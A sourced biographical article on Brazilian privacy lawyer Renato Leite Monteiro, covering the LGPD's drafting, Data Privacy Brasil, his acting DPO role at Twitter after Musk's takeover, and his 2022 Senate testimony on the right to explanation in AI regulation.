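# Renato Leite Monteiro: Brazilian data protection lawyer and co-founder of Data Privacy Brasil

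## Education, law practice and the founding of Data Privacy Brasil

Renato Leite Monteiro is a Brazilian privacy and data protection lawyer. He co-founded Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that teaches and researches the subject, and took part in the debates that led to Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD. In his doctoral thesis, he argues that people have a right to an explanation when software makes decisions about them. He later ran privacy at Twitter, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI / Panelist* page lists him as vice president for privacy, data protection and AI at e&, the Emirati technology group formerly known as Etisalat.

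### Education and legal practice

Most of the dates in his early career come from a single CV in BrCris' *Renato Leite Monteiro*, an entry in a Brazilian database of researchers. He seems to have written the CV himself, and it is the only source for several of the posts below. He studied law at the Federal University of Ceará, in the north-east of Brazil, from 2003 to 2007, and took a master's there from 2008 to 2010. The CV lists the master's as a degree in law and development, with a focus on the economic analysis of electronic crime. Oxford Internet Institute's *Renato Monteiro*, the profile for a later fellowship, gives the subject as constitutional law and fundamental rights, and he also calls it constitutional law in his own papers. One label may be the name of the programme and the other the topic of his dissertation.

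Monteiro joined Opice Blum, a São Paulo law firm, in 2010 and was senior counsel there until 2016, according to his CV. The title page of *Comentários ao Anteprojeto de Lei sobre Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2011), which he wrote with Lima, a colleague at the firm, lists him as working on internet law at Opice Blum. He was also teaching at FADISP, a law school in São Paulo.

In 2013 and 2014 he took two master of laws (LL.M.) degrees, one in global business law from New York University and the other in intellectual property and technology law from the National University of Singapore (NUS). He won the NYU@NUS Dean's Award, which suggests a joint programme. He also edited the *Singapore Law Review* and did research at NUS's Centre for Law & Business. This period overlaps with his years at Opice Blum, and his CV lists no leave.

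Monteiro next went to the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg (separate from the European Union), in 2014. Accounts of his role there differ. His CV lists him as an "expert" and visiting researcher, *Renato Leite Monteiro*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, as "Expert and Study Visitor", and his Oxford Internet Institute page as "visiting student". An expert advises an organisation and a study visitor learns from it, though he may have done both. In the acknowledgements to his thesis, *Desafios para a efetivação do direito à explicação na Lei Geral* (2021), Monteiro thanks Sophie Kwasny, a data protection official at the Council, for opening the door to his international work. The Oxford page also lists undated internships at the United Nations in New York and the Organization of American States in Washington.

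Back in Brazil, he spent part of 2014 as an assistant researcher at the technology and society centre of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro, and began to teach digital and international law at Mackenzie Presbyterian University in São Paulo. From 2017 he also supervised students on an FGV postgraduate course in intellectual property and new business models. In 2016 and 2017 he was the privacy specialist in the legal department of CETIP, a São Paulo company that ran securities markets.

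Monteiro then worked at the law firm Baptista Luz. His CV lists him as an associate consultant in charge of privacy and the regulation of new technologies, while his IAPP profile lists him as a partner, perhaps at a later date. In his thesis, he recalls building the firm's data protection team from nothing with his colleagues.

### What the LGPD does

The LGPD, Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018, governs how companies, public bodies and individuals may handle personal data. *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), the official text from the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, states in its first article that the law aims to protect freedom, privacy and the free development of each person's personality. By Monteiro's count, more than forty Brazilian rules already touched on privacy in one sector or another, and some of them conflicted.

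That count comes from Monteiro's *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados do Brasil*, an analysis that the law firm Baptista Luz published in July 2018, after the Senate had passed the bill and before the president signed it. The paper is rather optimistic, listing lower operating costs among the law's advantages, but it explains the mechanics clearly enough.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Collecting or using it requires one of ten legal grounds. One is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use data without asking, and for purposes beyond the original one, if its interest passes a proportionality test against the person's rights. There are fewer permitted grounds for using data on health, religion, political opinion, sexual life and similar matters. People can ask to see their data, correct or delete it, object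 to its use, get an explanation of that use, and transfer it to a competitor. Organisations must secure the data, keep records of what they do with it, and appoint an *encarregado*, the Brazilian counterpart of the data protection officer. The law also covers foreign companies that serve the Brazilian market.

Much of this follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Monteiro thought Brazil's version was better on one point. The Brazilian text normally excludes data that nobody can trace to a person, but covers them when someone uses them to build behavioural profiles.

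The ANPD, Brazil's national data protection authority, enforces the law by writing detailed rules, hearing complaints and imposing sanctions. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *LGPD em movimento* (2022), the authority started work only in November 2020, more than two years after Congress approved the law.

### A decade of drafts

Data Privacy Brasil's *Memória da LGPD*, a series of 18 interviews on the law's history, dates the start of the debate to about a decade before the vote in Congress. The formal process began in 2010, when the Ministry of Justice opened a public consultation on a first draft. A second consultation followed online in 2015. The two drew more than 2,500 contributions in total, a figure Monteiro gives both in the July analysis and in *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, his 2018 paper on the right to explanation.

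By the mid-2010s, several data protection bills were competing. Monteiro's *O Impacto do Projeto de Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2016), a set of slides for a banking conference, compares them. A 2012 bill in the Chamber of Deputies, prompted by digital marketing agencies, defined personal data as information allowing the exact and precise identification of a particular person. The government's bill, number 5276, reached the Chamber in May 2016 and covered anything related to an identifiable person, including location data and electronic identifiers. A great deal of online advertising would probably have escaped the 2012 definition, but escaping the government's would have been much harder.

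Businesses resisted throughout, but their objections changed. Rafael Zanatta, who was then at the consumer institute Idec and advocated against the companies' positions, described the changes to a committee of the Chamber in slides (Idec, 2017). Until 2013, companies opposed the creation of a data protection authority. From 2013 to 2015, they fought the rules on consent and tried to shape the clause on legitimate interest. After that, they lobbied to change the treatment of sensitive data and the rule that would make them liable for harm without proof of fault.

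Monteiro attributes the bill's passage first to the GDPR, which restricts transfers of data to countries with weaker protection, and to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy accused of exploiting personal data in election campaigns. Brazil also wanted to join the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies that expects its members to protect data. Meanwhile, Congress was considering automatically enrolling more than 30 million Brazilians in the register of people who pay their debts on time and letting them opt out, instead of asking them to opt in. Rodrigo Maia, the president of the Chamber, agreed that a general data protection law should come first. Monteiro counts this agreement among the main reasons the bill moved quickly in its last months. The Senate passed the bill on 10 July 2018.

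### His part in the law

In 2011 Monteiro and Lima went through the ministry's first draft of the bill article by article, over 47 pages. They found it well written and wanted fairly small changes. They defended including IP addresses in the definition of personal data, contrary to the practice of other countries, because an address combined with other data can identify an individual. They endorsed the draft's treatment of data processing as a risky activity, which means a victim has to prove harm and its cause but not negligence. They also asked for fines that reflect the gravity of the offence, the gain from it and the offender's means. On the last page they offer further comments and suggestions, as they would in a submission to the consultation, but there is no proof that they filed the document.

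His CV in BrCris lists him as a legal consultant to the Ministry of Justice on the data protection bill in 2015. If this is correct, he was close to the text in the year of the second consultation, during which the government added legitimate interest to the grounds for using data. But the CV is the only source found for the post, and its English version omits the ministry and describes him only as a legal adviser for the law.

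By June 2016, Monteiro was explaining the data protection bill in public. That month he told bankers at CIAB, the banks' technology conference, that the new authority's powers might conflict with those of the central bank and the securities regulator. He also pointed out that the bill, unlike European law, did not let private organisations process data on grounds of public interest.

The best evidence that Monteiro took a direct part in the legislative process is his talk at a Chamber of Deputies hearing on 5 April 2017. The Chamber keeps his slides, *Legítimos interesses* (2017), and another speaker's slides, from the Câmara dos Deputados' *Audiência Pública* (2017), confirm the date and the bills under discussion. Monteiro supported the legitimate interest clause, which businesses cared about most. He argued that, under the existing rules, companies had no clear legal ground for new uses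 of data except to ask for consent again and again. Legitimate interest would give data-driven businesses some legal certainty, he said, but it should not become a blank cheque. He asked the deputies how they would stop companies from using it to avoid consent altogether.

He also proposed that people who objected to a use of their data should not have to give reasons, and that the company should have to prove its legitimate interest. Companies relying on the clause should first carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people affected, and keep a minimum of documentation for inspectors. They should also tell people what the interest was. The law did not include a compulsory prior assessment. By his own account of the final text a year later, the authority may ask for an assessment when a company relies on legitimate interest, which is roughly what the bill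 already provided when he spoke.

Monteiro commented on the law, explained it and testified about it, but it is harder to establish whether he also helped draft it. In December 2018 he wrote in a footnote to the paper on explanation that he had collaborated actively in the discussions of the law. In the later Oxford Internet Institute profile, this became "discussions and drafting". The only support for the drafting claim is the unconfirmed consultancy of 2015 and profiles of this kind, which he presumably supplied or approved. The ANPD, in a tribute to the jurist Danilo Doneda, places Doneda at every important stage from the ministry's first draft to the creation of the authority. There is no similar third-party account of Monteiro. He would probably not dispute that Doneda had the larger role, since he writes in his thesis that without Doneda he and a whole generation of data protection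 researchers would probably not exist.

### Data Privacy Brasil

Monteiro founded Data Privacy Brasil with Bruno Bioni, a lawyer who has a doctorate from the University of São Paulo and wrote a book on the function and limits of consent in data protection. They became friends through their interest in the field. In his thesis acknowledgements, Monteiro describes the organisation as the daydream of two friends who thought they could help Brazil develop a culture of privacy.

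Data Privacy Brasil began as a training school in 2018, by its own account, which doesn't give a month. The timing was good, because Monteiro at first read the new law as requiring every organisation that handled personal data to have an *encarregado*, and organisations then had 18 months to prepare. Few people in Brazil could already have been trained for the role. By December he was signing himself as founder and coordinator.

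The research association followed in 2020 as a separate non-profit, although some of its researchers had worked under the Data Privacy Brasil name since 2019. According to IAPP's *Rafael Zanatta*, Zanatta joined Bioni and Monteiro in founding it after leading the digital rights programme at Idec, where he had brought class actions over privacy. The three already belonged to the same professional circles. Zanatta had addressed the Chamber's committee in 2017, a month after Monteiro, and Monteiro had credited him on a slide about the proportionality test.

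The school sold courses and the association did research and advocacy, but they shared a name and some staff. Data Privacy Brasil reports that it has trained more than 6,000 professionals, and it has run programmes for government institutions, the justice system and the ANPD itself. Its staff have investigated how public authorities use personal data, and they produce a podcast, *Dadocracia*. From September 2020 the association also ran a series of webinars on the law with financial support from Facebook's owner, Meta, which is itself subject to the law. Under the organisation's current funding policy, independent reviewers assess donations above 200,000 reais. The school and the association merged in 2026.

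Monteiro had left the management long before then. Data Privacy Brasil's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) names Bioni and Zanatta as the association's executive directors and lists Monteiro, by then at Twitter, as one of seven advisory board members. He was still on the board in the *Annual Report 2021* (2022). He therefore appears to have left the association's management between December 2018 and the end of 2020; the reports do not cover the school. He stayed involved, and in 2021 he thanked his colleagues at Twitter for letting him divide his time between the company, Data Privacy Brasil and his thesis. By the second half of 2026 he was on neither the organisation's advisory board nor its governing council, which Bioni chairs.

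## Data protection officer at Twitter and X

Monteiro joined Twitter in São Paulo in March 2020 as data protection counsel lead for Latin America. The date and title are self-reported; Lomas (2022) took them from his LinkedIn page for *After key privacy and security departures last week, Twitter names ‘acting DPO’*.

In July 2022 he became director of international privacy and data protection, and that summer he moved to Dublin, where Twitter had its European headquarters. According to the Irish Times, his teams covered Europe, the Middle East and Africa, North America, Latin America and Asia-Pacific. There is no record of any post in between. Damien Kieran, a lawyer, was still Twitter's most senior privacy executive, serving as both chief privacy officer and data protection officer (DPO).

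### Musk's takeover and the empty post

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter at the end of October 2022 and soon dismissed about 3,700 people, roughly half the staff. About 250 of the 500 employees in Dublin remained, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter meets Irish data protection watchdog*. Musk also relaunched the Twitter Blue subscription, letting anyone buy the blue tick of a verified account. Impersonators bought ticks, and the company paused sales within days.

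Kieran and Marianne Fogarty, the chief compliance officer, resigned on the night of 9 November, according to an internal message reported in BQ Prime's *Twitter’s Cybersecurity Chief Is Leaving The Social-Media Company*. IAPP's *Twitter's top privacy, security personnel resign amid company changes* (2022) gives the same date for the resignation of Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer. Kieran had previously run Twitter's litigation outside the United States, and IAPP's *Damien Kieran* lists him as the company's first DPO. He was the only person to have held the role, which Twitter created in 2018.

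Regulators reacted quickly. In the United States, Twitter was under a consent order with the Federal Trade Commission that required it to report regularly on how it protected users' data, and a spokesperson said the agency was prepared to use its powers. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission learned from the press that Kieran had left, as its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, confirmed for TechCrunch's *Twitter’s lead EU watchdog for data protection has fresh questions for Musk*. On Friday 11 November the commission asked Twitter for a meeting to find out who the new DPO was and whether Twitter was still making its decisions about European users' data in Dublin.

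### What the GDPR required of Twitter

Under the GDPR, a company must appoint a data protection officer (DPO) if its core business involves monitoring people regularly and on a large scale, as a social network's does. The DPO tells the company what the law requires, checks whether it complies, advises on impact assessments and acts as the regulator's contact. The company has to involve the DPO early in anything that concerns personal data. It may not tell the DPO how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management, but the company still makes the decisions and is legally responsible for them.

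In *Is Elon Musk’s Twitter about to fall out of the GDPR’s one-stop shop?*, published on the day of the meeting in November 2022, TechCrunch doubted that anyone qualified would want a senior compliance job at Twitter, partly because of the risk of personal liability. Alex Spiro, Musk's lawyer and by then Twitter's head of legal, had emailed staff that they faced no such risk. The Verge reported that one of the company's lawyers had told colleagues the opposite.

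The question about Dublin concerned the "one-stop shop". Normally, any national regulator in the EU can act against a company that handles the data of people in its country. But a company with a "main establishment" in one member state can deal mainly with that state's regulator, which becomes its lead authority. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the lead authority must share its draft decisions with the other regulators concerned and take account of their views. If one of them makes a reasoned objection and the lead authority will not amend the draft, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, decides.

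An office in Dublin was not enough to qualify. Doyle told Bloomberg that decisions about processing EU users' data had to "take place in that country, as well". This requirement is hard to meet for a company that designs its products in the United States, and Twitter had built an elaborate structure to meet it. According to TechCrunch, an Irish company with its own board was legally in charge of European users' data. New products had to go through privacy and security reviews, through which the Irish board learned what the American developers were planning. The board could raise concerns before a launch, and the developers were supposed to change the product in response. The Irish regulator held documents on this system and was supposed to receive the minutes of board meetings.

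An anonymous source told TechCrunch that the system had more or less stopped working under Musk. Developers no longer submitted products for review, the source said, and the Irish board learned nothing about what Musk was building. Only two directors remained, the minimum for a quorum. All of this comes from one source, and Twitter, which had stopped answering press enquiries, never gave its side. The Verge's reporting supports part of the account. An employee told The Verge that the team checking the new Twitter Blue for risks had seen it only the night before launch, and that nobody acted on the team's recommendations.

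If Twitter had lost the one-stop shop, regulators in all 27 member states could have opened their own investigations, and each could have fined it up to 4% of its annual worldwide turnover. TechCrunch noted that the French and German authorities had a reputation for moving faster than the Irish one. Even under the one-stop shop, they could take emergency measures if they saw an urgent risk to users in their own countries.

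### The appointment

The meeting took place on Monday 14 November, Musk's deadline for staff to return to the office or lose their jobs. Twitter told the Irish regulator that it would continue to make decisions about EU users' data in Dublin. It also named Monteiro as acting DPO and provided his contact details. The news came from the regulator rather than Twitter, when Doyle confirmed the appointment to Bloomberg. Daily Maverick published Bloomberg's report as *Twitter Turmoil Sparks ‘Close’ Privacy Scrutiny in EU*.

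Twitter gave no public reason for choosing him, but he was an obvious candidate. He was already in Dublin and running the privacy teams, and probably few of the remaining employees had both qualifications.

His appointment filled the vacancy within five days of Kieran's resignation. It could do much less to support Twitter's eligibility for the one-stop shop, which depended on who made the decisions, because a DPO does not make them. The regulator had little more than Twitter's assurance about who did, and Doyle said only that his office was still engaging with the company.

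Lomas also asked whether the word "acting" meant that Monteiro lacked the full responsibilities of a DPO, and whether European regulators would accept the title if so. The Irish regulator had not answered by the time the article appeared. The word may have meant little, since Musk liked odd job titles and had called himself "chief twit". The GDPR has no category of acting DPO, so Monteiro presumably had the same duties and protections as any other DPO.

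The French regulator, the CNIL, told TechCrunch that it would ask its Irish counterpart about the possible consequences of the changes at Twitter. It added that it did not yet have enough information to question the one-stop shop.

### Doubts later in November

The Irish regulator's relief did not last long. Twitter lost the last employees in its Brussels office, which handled relations with the EU institutions. Fortune's *Musk has sacked Twitter’s entire Brussels office* (2022) presented this as a step towards a clash with EU law, including the new Digital Services Act, which requires companies to take down illegal content. Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, visited Twitter's staff in Dublin the same week. He received firm commitments that European users' data would remain safe, but said he still needed to see concrete measures.

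Then Sinead McSweeney, Twitter's global vice president for public policy, obtained an injunction from an Irish court after telling it that Twitter was treating her as if she no longer worked there. Her employment dispute also mattered to the privacy regulator, which had to know who was still working in Dublin, and in what role, to judge whether anyone there could make decisions about data.

On 28 November Doyle said his office was "very concerned" and had written to Twitter again that morning. By then the regulator and Twitter were in almost daily contact. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s Twitter Risks Being EU Outlaw After Staff Exodus* (2022) reported that Monteiro's appointment had settled the regulator's original worry about the privacy chief's departure. The regulator now worried that Twitter might not have enough staff left to comply with the GDPR and other EU rules.

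The one-stop shop seems to have survived all this. In 2025, after Monteiro had left, the Irish regulator still considered itself the lead regulator in the company's European cases, including an inquiry opened that April into the use of public posts to train X's Grok AI models.

### The inquiry into leaked data

On 23 December 2022, less than six weeks after the meeting about the DPO, the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into Twitter on its own initiative. The press had reported that one or more datasets covering about 5.4 million Twitter users worldwide were available on the internet. The datasets matched Twitter IDs to email addresses, phone numbers or both, which can expose the person behind an anonymous account.

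Twitter had already notified the regulator of a data breach, and it claimed that the vulnerability behind that breach was the source of the collections. After asking Twitter about its compliance and receiving several replies, the regulator believed the company might have broken the GDPR, Ireland's Data Protection Act or both, according to the Data Protection Commission's announcement (2022). The announcement concerns Twitter's Irish company and does not mention Monteiro. As DPO he would normally have been the regulator's contact for the case, but there is no public account of what he did.

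The inquiry has no known outcome. The Data Protection Commission issued ten final decisions in 2025, and none concerns the leak. The case is also not among the cross-border inquiries that the Commission says reached a key stage that year. Any future decision will probably use a different company name, because Twitter's Irish company became X Internet Unlimited Company on 1 April 2025, according to the Commission's announcement of the Grok inquiry.

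The regulator may still be pursuing the case. It had 87 inquiries open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border, and it can be very slow. In October 2019 it opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on an Irish hospital laboratory, and it did not produce a draft decision until December 2025.

### Global head of privacy

By January 2023 Monteiro was handling privacy issues for Twitter's legal department, which had lost its senior leaders and their deputies. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Taps Mid-Level Lawyers After Cutting Top Legal Jobs* (2023), citing three people familiar with the matter, described him as one of several lawyers who had not been in line for leadership roles before the cuts. Christian Dowell, formerly of Yahoo, oversaw legal advice on products, and Jerusha Herman Roybal was responsible for commercial, corporate and international work.

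Bloomberg Law gave his title as global data protection officer, without "acting". Either Twitter had made the appointment permanent or the reporters left the word out. No announcement of a change has turned up.

He later became global head of privacy as well, though none of his profiles gives the date. According to his Oxford Internet Institute profile, he oversaw the company's worldwide privacy and data protection programme and led teams for legal advice, policy, programme management, operations, compliance, risk and engineering. That job is much broader than a DPO's. The GDPR lets a DPO hold other posts as long as they create no conflict of interest, and a conflict can arise when the same person decides how to use data and then checks whether that use is lawful. Kieran had also combined the DPO's role with a senior privacy post, and the Irish regulator is not known to have objected in either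 case.

According to the same profile, Monteiro oversaw X's "AI Governance structure", which in most companies would mean the internal rules and reviews for building and using AI systems. The work would have suited him, since he had written his doctoral thesis on explaining automated decisions. The Oxford Internet Institute's speaker biography, *Dr. Renato Leite Monteiro*, refers more vaguely to "complex privacy and AI challenges worldwide". Both texts read like material that he supplied, and neither identifies a system he reviewed or a rule he introduced. No independent account of his AI work at X has turned up, so there is no basis for crediting or blaming him for the company's decisions on AI.

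The date he left is also missing. A January 2023 Bloomberg Law report is the last dated evidence that he was in the job. His IAPP profile lists a talk on the rules for children online at the association's 2023 European congress, but not the post he held at the time. He probably stayed beyond July 2023, when Twitter became X, because several profiles list his titles under X, though people often use a former employer's new name. His Oxford fellowship began in October 2024, but this does not show when he left, because a visiting fellow can keep an outside job. By March 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review listed him at e&.

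## Present posts and public statements on AI regulation

Monteiro is a vice president at e&, but his full title varies between profiles. In MIT Sloan Management Review, it includes privacy, data protection and AI. An Oxford Internet Institute speaker biography adds "legal" and intellectual property, while IAPP lists him as "Vice President, Legal Assurance and Data Protection". These titles probably describe one job in the company's legal department, perhaps in different years.

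No start date has turned up for his job at e&, nor any sign that he has since moved. Profiles are weak evidence that he is still there, though, because people forget to update them. His IAPP biography, for example, still lists him as a partner at Baptista Luz, where he worked before Twitter. None of the profiles describes any specific work he has done at e&, such as a policy he wrote or an AI system he reviewed.

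Since October 2024 he has also been a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute. His stated aim there is for companies, academics, governments and civil society to work together on accountability, transparency duties and the right to explanation in AI. His profile gives no end date for the fellowship and lists no publications from it. He also belongs to the World Economic Forum's Global Coalition for Digital Safety, a group of companies, officials and campaigners concerned with harmful content online.

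Monteiro is on MIT Sloan Management Review's panel of AI experts, which the magazine and Boston Consulting Group question about how organisations put responsible AI into practice. In 2025 the panel debated whether human oversight can replace the need for AI systems to be explainable, a question very close to the subject of his thesis. Bioni was one of the experts interviewed, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability*. No answer from Monteiro to this or any other panel question has been found. The best evidence of his views on AI law is a speech he gave to a Senate commission in May 2022, when he still worked for Twitter.

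### Testimony to the Senate in 2022

Three bills on artificial intelligence were before the Brazilian Congress in 2022, and the Senate had set up a commission of jurists, including Doneda, to draft a single text to replace them. The commission heard Monteiro by video on the afternoon of 12 May, on a panel about explanation, human intervention and the correction of bias. The transcript is in Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The Senado Federal programme lists him for both Data Privacy Brasil and Twitter, and he introduced himself as a founder of Data Privacy Brasil and the privacy lead at Twitter, a company that the new law would regulate.

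Most of the legal half of his talk came from his thesis. He argued that a right to explanation already exists in Brazil, mainly in the LGPD, and that the hard part is making it work. By an explanation he meant information about the logic and criteria of an automated process, clear and full enough for the person affected to understand the process and challenge the result. He thought society as a whole should be able to understand it too. He did not want companies to publish their source code, because that would overload people with information they could not use.

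He listed three obstacles: companies keep the workings of their algorithms secret, most people lack the mathematics and programming to understand them, and some machine-learning systems are opaque by nature. He had little time, so he concentrated on secrecy. He had counted 14 passages in the LGPD that mention trade secrets, which he took as evidence that legislators already wanted to protect them. He added that disclosing how a system works could help people manipulate it.

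The point about manipulation is fair, but Twitter had an obvious interest in it. How often a law mentions trade secrets is weak evidence of how much they should weigh against a person's right to know why a decision went against them. Monteiro also asked for regulators with more capacity and independence to obtain information from companies. That would help with part of the problem, since a regulator can examine material that a company has good reason not to publish.

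He made his most concrete proposal in reply to questions. He said the kind of explanation a system needs should depend on how opaque the system is and how risky its use is. Whoever prepares the explanation should then consider the context, the recipient's needs, the system's complexity, and whether the recipient would be able to challenge the decision. A consumer, an engineer and a regulator would each get a different explanation. Someone refused a loan, for instance, might need the main reasons and a way to dispute them, while a regulator might need the test results.

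He also distinguished explanation from transparency. He said that duties to disclose information are a necessary first step, but that a company could disclose a great deal without helping anyone understand a decision. These points are sensible, but he offered no wording for the bill, no threshold for classifying a system as risky and no deadline for giving an explanation.

In the other half of his talk, Monteiro described Twitter's own work, especially on its image-cropping algorithm. In October 2020, users complained that the algorithm did not treat everyone equally. Twitter tested it and confirmed the unfairness, though Monteiro called the differences small. The company promised to stop using the algorithm and in May 2021 began showing standard-sized photos uncropped on phones. That August, it invited outside specialists to check the algorithm for further bias and other harms.

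Monteiro concluded that changing the product may do more good than improving or explaining the model. This fits his remark later in the session that the long-term aim should be to give people control over the algorithms they deal with. It also suggests a limit to his main argument, because even a perfect explanation of the cropping would have left the photos cropped, and users were better off once Twitter let them decide for themselves. That change also depended on Twitter's goodwill, and Musk bought the company less than six months after the hearing.

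He ended by warning the commission against rules that make it harder for new companies to enter the market, because such rules could concentrate power and leave citizens worse off. He did not say which rules he meant.

### Objections and the question of human review

The other three speakers on the panel shared many of his concerns, but each raised a difficulty for his approach.

Bruno Miragem, who spoke for the consumer law institute Brasilcon, thought that stating a duty of transparency was not enough. He cited a Superior Court of Justice precedent that gives consumers a right to know the criteria behind their credit scores. The court did not settle what information companies must provide or in what form, and Miragem thought the legislature should. Monteiro agreed that implementation was the real problem, but he had more confidence in existing legal instruments, such as impact reports and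 regulators' powers to demand information. The credit score example somewhat supports Miragem's view, because consumers already had the right but still could not tell what it entitled them to.

Bianca Kremer, of the teaching institute IDP and the organisation Coding Rights, argued that the AI law should not be an extension of the LGPD. She said that bias does not come only from databases and that the law should respond to how serious the possible harm is. Her main example was police use of facial recognition, which several American cities had banned. If the police stop the wrong person because of a faulty match, a later explanation of how the software compared the faces does little to undo the harm.

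Diego Machado, of the Federal University of Viçosa, wanted people to be able to contest whole systems as well as single decisions. He described a Dutch scheme that used machine learning to look for fraud in childcare benefits. He said some people received demands for more than €100,000 before the scheme's official launch. He recommended that the AI law make systems contestable by requiring developers to keep records of how they build, train and test them, and to assess their effects on fundamental rights throughout each system's life.

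Machado also doubted that explanations could do all that people ask of them. He said that the technical methods for producing them were not very reliable, and that an explanation is not a justification. Suppose a benefits office tells a family that its income pattern triggered a fraud alert. The family knows the cause but has no reason to accept that people with that income pattern should be suspected. Monteiro's definition partly addresses this, since he wanted explanations that people could use to challenge a decision. But deciding which criteria are acceptable would still require another rule.

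Two members of the commission then asked about human review. The LGPD lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, but a veto had removed a paragraph on human review. Filipe Medon asked whether the AI law should bring it back. Victor Marcel Pinheiro, who was chairing, asked how this could work for systems that make millions of decisions in a short time. That morning, Jamila Venturini, of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, had described how an algorithm decided who received Brazil's emergency aid during the pandemic, with no human review or administrative appeal, and how the resulting disputes overloaded the courts.

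Miragem considered a general right to human review unworkable and would have reserved it for the more serious risks. Instead of a review of their own case, people affected could ask for an audit of the system. Machado was inclined not to restore the paragraph. He preferred to involve humans throughout the design and use of a system, not only in reviewing decisions. Kremer ran out of time to discuss it.

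Monteiro gave a single answer to several of the questions, and in his testimony he took no position on two of the most practical choices facing the commission. He did not mention human review, and he did not address Pinheiro's question about whether the law should also cover systems that strongly influence a decision without making it alone, such as a score that a bank clerk almost always follows.

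### Brazil's AI bill

The commission's work led to Bill 2338/2023, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced. On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report, according to the committee's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes.

Monteiro's Oxford profile mentions "several testimonies" to the Senate on the bill since 2022, mainly about transparency and the right to explanation. The only testimony found is from the May 2022 hearing, which took place before the bill existed. According to a Senado Federal transcript, the temporary committee held a hearing on subjects including automated decisions and human oversight, but no evidence was found that he spoke there. He may also be counting written submissions, which the jurists' commission accepted until 10 June 2022. He had offered further help from himself and Twitter.

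The full Senate approved the bill in December 2024. The bill gives people affected by a high-risk AI system a right to an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction. They can also contest the result and ask for a review. Their right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

Some of this resembles Monteiro's proposal, which also called for explanations that help people contest decisions and took the level of risk into account. But he used risk to decide what kind of explanation a person should get, whereas the Senate's text uses it to decide who has these rights. Someone affected by a system outside the high-risk category would have to rely on the LGPD, which in his view already provides a right to explanation. He did not address human review.

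There is no evidence that his testimony influenced the text. The resemblance proves very little, because other speakers at the same hearing also wanted the duties to vary with risk, and Machado focused his talk on contestation.

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee held public hearings in 2025, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) analysed. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta said the text was still being prepared and needed prior talks with the Senate. The talks matter because the bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* names Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the deputy responsible for the unfinished report.

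By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described his work during the campaign. No report of a vote since the elections has turned up, so the bill was probably still pending in the Chamber in early December 2026, and the rights in the Senate's version could still change.

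A separate bill on the rights of consumers who deal with AI covers some of the same issues. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text with transparency duties, a right to human review of automated decisions, and audits against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Monteiro has made no known comment on either bill since he joined e&.
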